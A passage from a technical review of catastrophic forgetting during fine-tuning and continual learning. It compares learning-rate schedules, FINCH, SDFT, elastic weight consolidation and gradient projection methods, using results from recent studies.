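Rofin and colleagues blame overtraining on the way developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. They estimated sharpness by making tiny random changes to a model's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. Sharpness rose during pretraining in five families of language models. Two of them, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, were trained at a constant learning rate for a long period before the rate was lowered. Their sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned saved versions of SmolLM3-3B for 500 steps each, forgetting also jumped at the point in pretraining where the rate began to fall.

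But their direct test of the cause failed. They continued pretraining SmolLM3-3B for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness was similar in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that the change in training data disturbed it.

Learning rate decay also can't be the only cause. In Springer and colleagues' controlled tests, the rate fell to zero in every pretraining run, but longer runs produced more fragile models. However, longer runs spend more steps at low rates, which may give sharpness more time to build up.

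Experiments that deliberately varied the pretraining rate give better evidence of its role. Marek and colleagues pretrained their small models at different rates to the same English loss, then fine-tuned them to the same Spanish loss. The models pretrained at higher rates forgot less English. Neither a better starting model nor less new learning can explain the difference, because the models had equal English loss before fine-tuning and equal Spanish loss after it.

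Watts and colleagues found the same with 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on code. Higher peak learning rates in pretraining gave less forgetting at the same fine-tuning loss, even when they made the original model slightly worse. Shorter decay periods helped too. Decaying the rate over the last 20% of pretraining gave the best model before fine-tuning, but decaying it over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best trade-off afterwards. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) left out the decay altogether. Their models with 1 and 8 billion weights performed better after fine-tuning than models pretrained with decay, although decay could give better results before fine-tuning.

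A high learning rate in pretraining therefore reduces forgetting by keeping the model in flatter regions, where later changes do less harm, and a low rate in fine-tuning helps by keeping those changes small. In 2020, Mirzadeh and colleagues similarly recommended lowering the rate slightly with each new task.

Sharpness-aware minimisation also reduces sharpness, but without changing the learning rate. It moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours regions where small weight changes raise the loss only slightly, but roughly doubles the computation per step. In Watts and colleagues' 60-million-weight models, it cut the rise in old-task loss after fine-tuning on code from 0.5 to 0.1, at the same fine-tuning loss. The old-task loss rose less because it was flatter in the direction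 the weights moved, not because they moved less.

Using it only for a final 50 billion tokens of OLMo-2-1B's training reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on one maths dataset, 22% on another, and 35% on instructions. It didn't reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on text about music, and Watts and colleagues don't yet know why.

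## How much new learning a low rate costs in language models

A low learning rate reduces representation drift, but it needs more steps to reach the same loss. When the amount of training is limited, a low rate can therefore reduce accuracy on the new task. Three recent studies seem to conflict on the size of this reduction, with estimates ranging from almost nothing to more than half of the new learning. All three used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to predict each token of the written answer to a prompt.

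### A small cost on medical calculations

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, taught models to do clinical calculations. Their main dataset, MedCalc, has about 10,100 training examples, each with a short patient note, a question such as what the patient scores on a risk scale, and a worked solution. They measured general ability by the average score on instruction following, school maths and programming. They left programming out of Gemma's average because Gemma was weak at it from the start.

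The table compares a learning rate of 0.000001 (low) with one five times higher.

| Model | New task, low | New task, high | General ability, low | General ability, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5% | 54.6% | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 57.8% | 78.4% | 54.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9% | 55.1% | 67.3% | 26.6% |

On average, models trained at the low rate scored 2.4 points lower on the new task but 31 points higher on general ability than those trained at the higher rate. Low rates also gave a better trade-off on a shopping dataset, where the model judged how well a product matched a search query. But when the training answers contained only a label and no reasoning, the higher rate did about as well as the low one.

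Lin and colleagues explain this by the number of "hard" tokens, which are tokens the model gives a low probability. A bare label contains fewer of them than a page of reasoning. In their theory, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of hard tokens per example, so quadrupling s would halve that step.

They also derive an upper limit on the damage at a fixed amount of new learning. If the new-task loss has to fall by Δ, the old-task loss rises by at most

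k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where λ is the effective step size and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, which fits the diminishing returns that Marek and colleagues measured. The derivation treats each update as a blend of the model's current predictions and the training data's, which is only an approximation to fine-tuning.

A learning rate can also be too low. When Lin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B on 395,000 maths examples, a rate of 0.000005 gave the best trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities, while 0.0000005 limited the new learning. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports that sensitivity to the rate varied with the model and the new task, and that no rate was safe in every case. In its tests, some updates damaged old abilities without improving the new task.

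### A large cost on invented facts

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues trained a model on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so that no model could already know the facts. After training, the model had to pick the right answers to 400 reworded questions.

They chose the ordinary run by its new-task score. For the low-rate run, they used the highest learning rate that kept the average drop on four general benchmarks under 2 points. Qwen3-4B's score on the invented facts rose from 53.5% to 83.5% in the ordinary run, but only to 65.8% at the low rate. Its average benchmark score fell 9.6 points in the ordinary run and 1.5 points at the low rate.

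They ran the same comparison on undergraduate chemistry questions and on following instructions in Galician. For the Galician score, a judging model compared each fine-tuned model's language quality with the original's, so the original scores 50 by definition. Each result below gives the new-task score, then the average change on the general benchmarks. FINCH is their own learning-rate schedule.

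| Task and model | Start | Ordinary | Low rate | FINCH | Gain kept at low rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, Qwen3-4B | 53.5 | 83.5 / −9.6 | 65.8 / −1.5 | 83.3 / +0.1 | 41% |
| Facts, Llama-3-8B | 52.8 | 83.3 / −9.0 | 69.5 / −1.4 | 84.3 / −1.2 | 55% |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-4B | 29.2 | 62.5 / −10.9 | 56.7 / +0.6 | 65.0 / −1.6 | 83% |
| Chemistry, Llama-3-8B | 38.3 | 55.8 / −9.6 | 51.7 / −0.1 | 56.7 / +1.7 | 77% |
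| Galician, Qwen3-4B | 50.0 | 89.0 / −14.3 | 77.5 / −0.7 | 90.0 / −2.4 | 71% |
| Galician, Llama-3-8B | 50.0 | 97.0 / −8.5 | 94.0 / −1.8 | 98.5 / −0.5 | 94% |

The low rate prevented most of the forgetting in every case, but how much it reduced new learning varied widely. The reduction was by far the largest on the invented facts.

### FINCH, a rate that rises as the loss falls

FINCH starts from an upper limit on forgetting in a single step. If L is the loss on the current batch of examples, the old-task loss rises by at most

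C₁η√L + C₂η²L

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The argument runs as follows:

1. A small update can change the log-probability of an old answer only in proportion to the distance the weights move, plus a smaller term for curvature.
2. In plain gradient descent, that distance is η times the size of the gradient.
3. The gradient depends on the gap between the predicted and the correct probabilities. This gap must be small when the loss is small, so the gradient is at most a constant times √L.

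Both terms in the limit depend on η and L only through η√L. Prashant and colleagues therefore keep that product at a fixed value κ by setting

η = κ/√L

The rate is half as high at a loss of 4 as at a loss of 1, and twice as high at a loss of 0.25. In practice, the rate is based on a running average of the loss, so that one odd batch doesn't change it much, and is capped at 0.00005.

Actual forgetting may be far below the limit, which Prashant and colleagues don't claim is tight. The limit assumes that every step goes in the most harmful direction, as the curvature bound did in the two-weight network. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the gradient for each weight, so a high loss doesn't necessarily produce a large step. Over T steps, the limit grows with Tκ, so halving κ and training for twice as long leaves it unchanged.

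The case for FINCH therefore rests on its results, which are good. On the invented facts, Qwen3-4B learned almost as much as in the ordinary run, with no average loss on the four benchmarks. Over all six comparisons, Prashant and colleagues calculate that FINCH reduced forgetting by 93%. By the same calculation, the ordinary low rate reduced it by 92%, so FINCH's advantage is that it preserved the new learning.

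After Qwen3-4B learned the invented facts with FINCH, its score on a test of common misconceptions still fell by 2.6 points, compared with 13.9 points in the ordinary run. Its stated confidence also became a less reliable guide to whether it was right, though the decline was again smaller than in the ordinary run.

The schedule may work because it keeps the learning rate low while the new material is most unfamiliar, then raises it. But Sobocińska's tests of rising schedules showed that starting slowly is not a reliable remedy.

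### Tool use and the bar exam

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found that a low learning rate reduced new learning a little in some cases and a lot in others, with the same model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for two epochs on each of three tasks, trying seven learning rates and three batch sizes (the number of examples per step).

One task was to choose the right software tool for a request and fill in its inputs. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 64, the model scored 67.35% on this task, and its average on six general tests fell from 64.97% to 54.26%. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16, it scored 66.32%, and its general average fell only to 63.54%. The model's tool-use score was 1.03 points lower with the second setting, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, while its general average was about 9.3 points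 higher.

On another benchmark, a lower learning rate and smaller batch size led to more new learning and less forgetting. Joshi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. At a rate of 0.00005, the model gained 9.3 points and lost 33.0 on other abilities. At 0.00001 and the smaller batch size, it gained 12.1 points and lost nothing on average. When they trained the same model to follow formatting instructions, the second setting reduced the gain from 22.6 points to 18.2, but it also reduced the loss of other abilities from 25.9 points to 1.6.

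The bar exam was much harder to learn without forgetting. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,501 legal questions with explanations. The best gain on the exam was 7.3 points when they allowed an average loss of at most 2 points on nine groups of general tests, and it was the same when they allowed 3. Without a limit, the model gained 23.3 points on the exam but lost 9.9 on the general tests.

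Most of the damage was on tests where the model had to write out its answers. At the highest learning rate, scores on these tests fell by about 20 to 49 points, depending on the task and training method, while scores on tests with fixed answer options fell by 3 to 8. After the bar-exam run with the 9.9-point loss, the general knowledge score was almost unchanged at 71.6%, but maths fell from 72.3% to 52.9% and instruction following from 73.3% to 50.4%. Safety scores also fell, from 21.5% to 10.7% for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the model's safety training) and from 77.2% to 65.2% for handling harmful requests.

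Lin and colleagues likewise found that higher rates lowered scores less on multiple-choice tests than on maths and programming tests. The model may therefore keep its knowledge but become worse at producing usable answers. Prashant and colleagues saw one sign of this after training Qwen3-4B on the invented facts at the ordinary rate. Its average response on the instruction-following test shrank from 1,721 characters to 572. Testing only with multiple-choice questions could miss much of the forgetting.

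### Training on the model's own outputs

Another explanation for forgetting is the source of the training text. Ordinary SFT is "off-policy", meaning that the model learns from answers somebody else wrote, whereas in "on-policy" training it learns from answers it has just generated.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a way to do this with ordinary example answers. One model serves as both a teacher, which is given the question and an example answer, and a student, which is given only the question. The student generates an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

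On tool use, the original model solved 42% of the examples by itself, but when it was shown an example answer, as the teacher is, it solved all of them. The teacher's predictions were about half as far from the original model's as those of a model trained with SFT. The student therefore has to change less, and it trains on the kind of text it will have to produce.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that models learned more and forgot less with SDFT than with SFT. To test how well models learn new facts, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training. The model gave fully correct answers to 89% of test questions with SDFT and 80% with SFT. On questions that used the facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%. This comparison didn't measure how much the model forgot with either method.

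*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a theoretical case for self-distillation. In its model of reasoning, self-distillation keeps the old ways of reaching a correct answer, while SFT can overwrite those that conflict with the new examples.

Joshi and colleagues dispute that on-policy training is what prevents forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues had chosen each method's settings by its new-task score alone. Joshi and colleagues instead chose settings by gain and retention together, either limiting the average loss of old abilities or maximising

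new-task gain − average loss of old abilities

The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B in percentage points. The last column shows the gain and then the loss under the combined score.

| Task | Method | Best gain, loss up to 2 | Best gain, loss up to 3 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 35.6 | 34.6 / 1.4 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 31.2 | 36.0 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | SFT | 25.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 / 2.8 |
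| Tool use | SDFT | 27.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 7.3 | 7.3 | 23.3 / 9.9 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 8.6 | 18.5 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

With well-chosen settings, SFT was about as good as SDFT on chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, SDFT was clearly better once the limit on forgetting was 3 points. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but at high enough rates, models trained with it also lost more than 12 points of general ability. Training on a model's own outputs is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for low forgetting.

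*iSDFT* (2026) gives a reason SDFT still needs tuning. The standard method pulls the student all the way to the teacher's predictions, which maximizes plasticity.

The source of the training text may still matter. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that, on programming problems, SFT on the teacher's successful answers led to less learning and more forgetting than on-policy training. Both methods used the same kind of teacher, so this is better evidence for on-policy training than a comparison with answers from an outside source. But a lower learning rate might have narrowed this gap too.

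SDFT is also slower than SFT, because the student has to write an answer to every training question. Shenfeld and colleagues say it takes about 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time. Joshi and colleagues estimate that training costs 1.9 times as much. With a 3-billion-weight model, SDFT did worse than SFT, apparently because the model was too weak to make good use of the example answers.

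### Why the costs differ

The studies disagree less when they use the same data. Prashant et al. and Joshi et al. both trained models on the same chemistry questions and looked for settings that lost less than about 2 points of general ability. The low rate kept 77% to 83% of the gain in one study and 94% in the other, even though the models and general tests differed. Most of the disagreement is therefore about invented facts and the bar exam.

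Small changes to the weights may be enough when a model already has most of the skill it is being taught. Lin and colleagues found that on MedCalc, their models already gave most tokens in the worked solutions a high probability, with medians near 1, although they often got the final answer wrong. By contrast, a model can't work out an invented author's birthplace from anything it learned before.

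*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) supports this by comparing models fine-tuned on the same new material. Some had a little text on the subject in their pretraining data, in one case 2% of the total, and others had none. Those with none started fine-tuning with a higher loss on the subject, needed more aggressive training and forgot more general knowledge.

The bar exam may be closer to learning facts than its name suggests, because many of the test questions are rewordings of training questions, and a model can raise its score by remembering particular items. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the score reflects both recall and legal reasoning.

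However, learning new facts doesn't always cause a large loss of general ability. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six models on web pages collected after their original training data ended. Five of the six got better at questions about later news, and every model's average score for general ability stayed within one point of the original. Many of the pages were new copies of older ones, which acted as replay. Even so, the best learning rate for news knowledge differed from the best rate for general ability by about a factor of ten.

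Their averages also hide a good deal of forgetting. On true-or-false questions about later events, OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 25.3% and from right to wrong on 13.1%. Some of those changes are probably due to guessing.

Training length varied widely across the studies. Lin and colleagues trained on MedCalc for 20 epochs, and Gemma3-4B did best at the low rate around epoch 12, after roughly 7,600 steps. Prashant and colleagues trained on the invented facts for at most five epochs, or about 1,100 steps. Joshi and colleagues trained on the bar exam for two epochs, or fewer than 200 steps. The step counts assume a batch size of 16, the smallest in each study.

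Researchers also differ in what they call a low rate. The lowest rate that Prashant and colleagues tried, 0.000005, was the high rate in Lin and colleagues' table. Whether a rate is safe or harmful depends on the number of training steps.

Joshi and colleagues' tool-use result shows how extra steps can make up for a lower rate. The gentler run used a fifth of the rate but took four times as many steps because its batches were smaller. Compared with the other run, its learning rate times the number of steps was 80% as large, and its rate squared times the number of steps was 16% as large. By the rough estimates given earlier, steady movement scales with the first quantity and random noise with the second, so the gentler run should keep most of the learning and avoid most of the forgetting due to noise. That is close to what happened, although AdamW and changing learning rates make the calculation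 approximate.

They also tested longer training on chemistry, where a third epoch at a low rate brought a small improvement but didn't match the gains from two epochs at a higher rate. This is weak evidence against the training-time explanation, because a third epoch adds only 50% more steps, and a run at a fifth of the rate would need about five times as many steps to catch up.

A better test would train a model on the invented facts at a low rate until its score stopped rising. None of the three studies reports such a test, so we don't know how much of the 17.7-point gap on Qwen3-4B would close with longer training. Extra passes might not close it, because repeating a small dataset many times can lead a model to memorise the wording of the answers without being able to use the facts elsewhere.

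FINCH taught the same model the same facts in at most five epochs with no average benchmark loss, which shows that the gap isn't inherent in the facts.

Choosing a learning rate by new-task score alone can slightly improve that score while greatly reducing general ability. In Joshi and colleagues' chemistry experiment, the SFT model chosen this way scored 2.2 points higher on the new task than the one chosen by the combined score, but 7.1 points lower on general ability. This practice is probably part of the reason SFT has a reputation for forgetting.

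The selection rule can't explain all the differences in forgetting. On tool use and the bar exam, both rules picked the same SFT settings. Even when Joshi and colleagues looked only at the new-task score, they had trouble reproducing as much forgetting from SFT as Shenfeld and colleagues had reported, and they don't know why. Lin and colleagues also chose their checkpoints (saved versions of the model) by new-task score, yet their low-rate models kept most of their general ability.

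By the combined score, Prashant and colleagues' results favor the low rate for chemistry and the ordinary rate for the invented facts. With Qwen3-4B, the low rate scores 28.1 on chemistry, compared with 22.4 for the ordinary rate. On the invented facts, the ordinary rate scores 20.4, compared with 10.8 for the low rate, despite causing much more forgetting. Llama-3-8B shows the same reversal. Choosing the rate better can therefore prevent needless forgetting when a model learns chemistry, but with the facts it only trades more forgetting for more learning, or the reverse. FINCH scores 29.9 on the facts with Qwen3-4B, higher than either fixed rate.

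### Finding a good rate

Testing every setting on a long list of old abilities takes a lot of work. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the training run itself, but neither the new-task loss nor the distance the weights had moved clearly distinguished the runs with catastrophic forgetting from the others, so researchers still have to test the old abilities.

A few tests may be enough to choose the settings, because most of the old abilities rose and fell together. Joshi and colleagues used the chemistry runs to pick three tests, covering general knowledge, maths and harmful requests. On tool use and the bar exam, these three led to the same settings as the full set of nine.

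They also tried a shorter search for SFT. It starts with the smallest batch size and a middle learning rate, then tries lower rates if the average loss is above 2 points and higher rates otherwise. Finally, it checks whether a larger batch size helps. This search took four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best combined score on chemistry and tool use, and came within 2.7 points of it on the bar exam.

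A limit on the average loss allows large losses on single abilities. The SFT model that Joshi and colleagues selected for chemistry lost only 1.4 points on average, but its instruction following fell by 9.0 points while its programming improved by 5.8. With nine equally weighted tests, a 2-point limit would allow one test to fall by 18 points if the rest held steady. Abilities that a model must not lose, such as refusing harmful requests, need their own limits.

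## Slowing only the weights that old tasks need

A single low learning rate slows every weight, including those the old tasks hardly use. Selective methods estimate which weights the old tasks depend on and restrict only those. In the two-weight example, slowing the right weight nearly eliminated forgetting. The right weights are harder to find in a large network, and each new task adds more to protect.

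### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best-known selective method. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived it from Bayes' rule. Suppose a network has learned task A and now has to learn task B. We want the most probable weights given the data from both:

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

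The first term on the right is the negative of the new task's loss. The second term contains all the information task A provides about the weights, so if we knew it, we could discard the old data.

Nobody can compute that second term exactly for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate p(θ | A) by a bell curve centred on θ*, the weights at the end of task A, and treat the weights as independent of each other. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, so training on task B minimises

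L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Fᵢ, the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how much the old task depends on weight i. To compute it, we take old inputs, draw answers from the model's predicted probabilities, and average the squared derivative of each answer's log-probability with respect to weight i. Near a minimum, this average equals the curvature of the old loss with respect to that weight. The penalty is therefore the earlier curvature estimate of forgetting, ½ΔwᵀHΔw, without the terms that link different weights.

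### Why a spring differs from a slower rate

The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value with a force of λFᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ), which grows with distance, as in a spring. Suppose the new-task loss for one weight is ½a(θ − b)², so the new task alone would move it to b. With the penalty, training settles at

θ = (ab + λFθ*) / (a + λF)

As λ approaches 0, this approaches b, the result of ordinary training. As λ approaches infinity, it approaches θ*, so the penalty in effect freezes every weight with F above zero. A weight with F = 0 stays free to change at any λ. Lowering a weight's learning rate doesn't change where it ends up. The ordinary update doesn't include the old value θ*, so a slowed weight still reaches b if it gets enough steps.

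In the two-weight network, F is 1 for u and 0 for v. On the compatible task, EWC ends at u = 1, v = 2 for any λ above zero, and both losses are zero, whereas slowing u to a tenth of v's rate left a small amount of forgetting. When λ is small, however, training first goes to about (2, 1), as it does without the penalty, and then moves slowly along the line u + v = 3 to (1, 2), so the old task gets worse before it recovers.

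On the conflicting task, EWC ends at u = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, u is 2 and both losses are 0.5. Changing λ only moves the result along the same trade-off curve as before.

A large λ may also force us to lower the learning rate for every weight. The penalty adds λF to the curvature of the training loss, and steps that are too long for that curvature overshoot.

### The original results

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained small networks on three tasks in turn. Each task was to recognise the same handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently. With plain training, the network forgot the first task. Penalising changes to all the weights equally preserved that task much better, but the network could no longer learn the second one properly. With EWC, it learned all three and kept high accuracy on the old ones.

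In the two-weight network, equal springs keep the weights on the straight line from (1, 0) to (2, 1), so the result is the same as stopping ordinary training early. But the importance estimates may matter less in practice than the digit experiment suggests. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) cites later experiments in which equal stiffness often worked about as well as Fisher-based stiffness.

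EWC also let one network learn several Atari games in turn. Kirkpatrick and colleagues scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, then added the scores for ten games. With plain training, the total never rose above 1. EWC did much better, though not as well as ten separate networks. The agent had other help, including a separate memory of recent play and a few reserved weights for each game.

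They then tested the importance estimates by adding random noise to a trained network's weights. Noise that mostly avoided the weights with high F did less harm than noise spread evenly, so F does carry information about importance. But when the noise was limited to changes that should have no effect according to the Fisher matrix, it did as much harm as the noise that mostly avoided high-F weights. EWC therefore leaves some weights too free to change.

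Researchers also have to find the right λ by trial. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 on Atari. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that, in a different reinforcement-learning setting, 25 worked best among five values from 12 to 175.

### Well-learned examples may get little protection

Many programs compute F from the recorded answers instead of answers drawn from the model. This version is called the empirical Fisher. When the two-weight network has learned the old task perfectly, its error is zero, so the gradient and the empirical Fisher for u are also zero, and EWC doesn't protect u. With answers drawn from the model, F for u is 1, the correct value.

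Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, explains that the empirical version's penalty resists changes in each old example's loss in proportion to how steep that loss is now. Let gₙ be the gradient of the loss on old example n, and δ the change in the weights. To a first approximation, the loss on that example changes by gₙ·δ. Squaring this change, averaging over the old examples, and dropping the terms that link different weights gives the EWC penalty.

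The loss is nearly flat for examples the model already gets right with confidence. In a two-way classification, the gradient at the output is proportional to the probability given to the wrong answer. The Fisher squares this gradient, so an example where that probability is 40% counts 1,600 times as much as one where it is 1%, if the two are otherwise alike. Yet the model can forget the second just as easily. Wiest also found that corrupted examples with high losses dominate the empirical Fisher, so a large part of EWC's penalty may protect bad data.

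Wiest's remedy divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient at the output. In the two-weight network, a leftover error of 0.1 gives u an empirical Fisher of 0.01, and the division restores it to 1. The division can't help if the error is exactly zero, because the contribution is then zero too. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of objects, this change alone raised accuracy over EWC by 2.00 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 3.07. The gain is modest, so the flaw probably accounts for only a small part of the accuracy EWC loses.

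### A learning rate for each neuron

Protecting weights one at a time can also miss weights that matter together. Suppose a signal can reach an important neuron only through two connections in a row, and both have weights close to zero. Changing either weight alone does almost nothing, so both look unimportant. If new training raises both, the signal gets through and disturbs the neuron.

Paik, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Neuron-level Plasticity Control*, therefore set one learning rate for all the connections coming into a neuron. They measure the neuron's importance C by multiplying its activity by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activity, taking the absolute value, and dividing by the average for the layer. An average neuron has C = 1. The learning rate η then minimises the sum of two costs:

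a₁C tanh(b₁η) + a₂(1 − tanh(b₂η))

The first is the cost in stability. It starts at zero and rises with η, up to a limit proportional to the neuron's importance. The second is the cost in plasticity, which is highest when the neuron can't learn and falls as η rises. Setting the derivative to zero and approximating for small η gives

η = α√(√(β/C) − 1)

when C is below β, and zero otherwise, with an upper limit so that unimportant neurons don't get enormous rates. The constants α and β absorb the a's and b's, and in practice researchers tune them directly.

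Paik and colleagues used α = 0.1 and β = 0.7, and capped the learning rate at 0.1. A neuron with importance C below about 0.18 trains at this full rate. The rate falls to 0.064 at C = 0.35 and 0.028 at C = 0.6, and is zero from C = 0.7. The method therefore freezes even neurons of average importance, rather than just lowering their learning rates.

This method stores one number per neuron, while EWC stores an old value and an importance for every weight. But this method doesn't pull weights back toward their old values, so the weights of a neuron with a small but positive learning rate can drift far during a long task.

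In a small image network, Paik and colleagues compared their method with a version that set a learning rate for each connection instead. The two restricted similar numbers of weights, but the connection version was much worse at preserving old tasks. After a second task, the activity of the most important tenth of neurons in one layer had changed by 0.094 on average, compared with 0.667 for the least important tenth. The two coefficients in the averaging formula for C are probably swapped, which matters for anyone reproducing the method. With the printed settings, the formula keeps 0.1% or less of C's previous value at each step, so the old task's importance would be lost at once.

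### Blocking directions instead of weights

Gradient projection protects combinations of weights. If a layer computes Wx, a change ΔW alters its output for an old input by ΔW·x_old. The output stays the same if that product is zero. Projection methods therefore record which directions the old inputs to each layer occupy, and remove those directions from every new gradient:

ΔW = −ηGP, where Px_old = 0

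G is the new-task gradient for the layer, and P is the projection.

In the original two-weight example, the old input lies along the first axis, so projection has the same effect as freezing u. Suppose instead that the old task has both inputs on and the new task has only the first on, so the old output is u + v and the new output is u. Freezing u prevents all new learning, while freezing v lets changes to u disturb the old task. Unlike any choice of frozen weights, projection teaches the new task and keeps u + v constant, because it raises u and lowers v by the same amount.

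Old inputs to a real layer usually vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so strict projection would leave almost no directions free for new learning. The methods therefore ignore directions in which the old inputs vary little. The cutoff is another setting that trades performance on old tasks against performance on new ones.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, show how the trade-off can return even without loosening the projection. They made the networks better at learning by using a newer image network, ConvNeXt, and adding spectral regularisation, a penalty that keeps each layer's weight matrix from favouring a few directions. The table shows results for one projection method, AdamNSCL. Each cell gives average accuracy just after learning a task, then forgetting, then final accuracy, in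 percentage points. The first row comes from the method's original paper, which used a different network.

| Setup | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | TinyImageNet, 25 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older network | 75.2 / 1.6 / 73.8 | 79.4 / 3.7 / 76.0 | 64.1 / 6.1 / 58.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 86.2 / 9.2 / 78.0 | 89.3 / 14.0 / 76.0 | 68.7 / 16.7 / 52.7 |
| ConvNeXt, spectral regularisation | 89.6 / 8.4 / 82.0 | 93.1 / 10.7 / 82.9 | 77.5 / 9.1 / 68.8 |
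| The same with backGP | 87.9 / 1.4 / 86.6 | 91.2 / 0.9 / 90.3 | 74.1 / 0.9 / 73.2 |

Together, the two changes raised new-task accuracy by 13 to 14 points and brought forgetting back to around 10 points. But the extra forgetting came with the new network. Spectral regularisation both improved learning and reduced forgetting, so better learning doesn't have to increase forgetting.

Peng and colleagues then added backGP, which removed most of the forgetting but reduced new learning by 1.7 to 3.4 points. Ordinary projection is based only on a layer's inputs. Whether a change does damage also depends on how later layers process the result, so backGP also blocks changes in the output directions to which the old loss was sensitive. The new update is BGP, with a second projection B on the other side of the gradient.

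Peng and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to the directions in which training on a new task moves the weights. Random updates would mostly miss the directions in which the old task's loss curves sharply, but nearly 10% of the actual update lay in the most sharply curved 0.06% of directions, even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. Such updates caused roughly a thousand times as much forgetting as random ones of the same size. Projection reduced this factor to about a hundred.

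They trace the cause to the old weights, which pass signals mainly along a few strong directions. The new task's gradients pass through the same weights, so they come out along the same directions. The proof covers only the first step in networks without nonlinearities, but measurements in ordinary networks agree with it.

These results also relied on freezing some weights completely. Peng and colleagues froze all the biases, the normalisation weights, the smallest layers and one layer in each block after the first task, because networks trained with the older projection methods still forgot catastrophically without this. Each task also had its own output layer.

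### How protection builds up

Every selective method has to protect more as tasks accumulate. EWC adds a new set of springs after each task, or adds the new stiffness to a running total. In the one-weight example, suppose each of t old tasks has added the same stiffness λF. A new task then moves the weight only a fraction

a / (a + tλF)

of the way to the value it wants. If λF equals a, this is 1/2 for the second task, 1/10 for the tenth and 1/100 for the hundredth. *NORACL* (2026) derives the same kind of decline for EWC in a simple network of fixed size, where the share of new information the weights can store falls as a power of the number of tasks. *SLE-FNO* (2026) likewise warns that large Fisher values or a large λ can make later tasks slower or harder to learn.

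With gradient projection, free directions run out. If a layer has 512 input directions and each task uses 40 new ones, only 32 are left after 12 tasks, too few for the thirteenth. Tasks that share directions use fewer new ones, but a new task can't change the weights along directions that old tasks use, even if it needs to. PackNet ran out of free weights in a similar way.

This rigidity isn't always a mistake. When every old task adds stiffness equal to a, the one-weight formula gives exactly the average of all the tasks' optimal values. The hundredth task then contributes a hundredth of the average, the same as each of the others.

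Levinstein and colleagues prove that slowing the weights more as tasks accumulate can be the best choice. They study linear models that face tasks in random order, where some set of weights solves every task. Pulling the weights towards their latest values, with a strength that increases on the right schedule, guarantees an expected loss that falls as 1/k after k tasks, and no method can guarantee a faster rate. The best known guarantee without any pull is 1/k^¼, though the true rate may be better.

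They also show that taking fewer steps on each task has much the same effect as a stronger pull. If the strength has to stay fixed, both versions of their near-optimal rule for k tasks remove a fraction 1/ln k of the error in the steepest direction on each task. That is about 22% for 100 tasks and 14% for 1,000. Stopping early only left the new task unfinished in the two-weight example, but it is useful in Levinstein and colleagues' setting because later tasks provide more evidence about the same solution, so no single task has to be learned fully.

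The result depends on the tasks sharing a solution. If the right answers change over time, a learner that gives every old task equal importance will get steadily worse at the current one.

### Synapses with more than one speed

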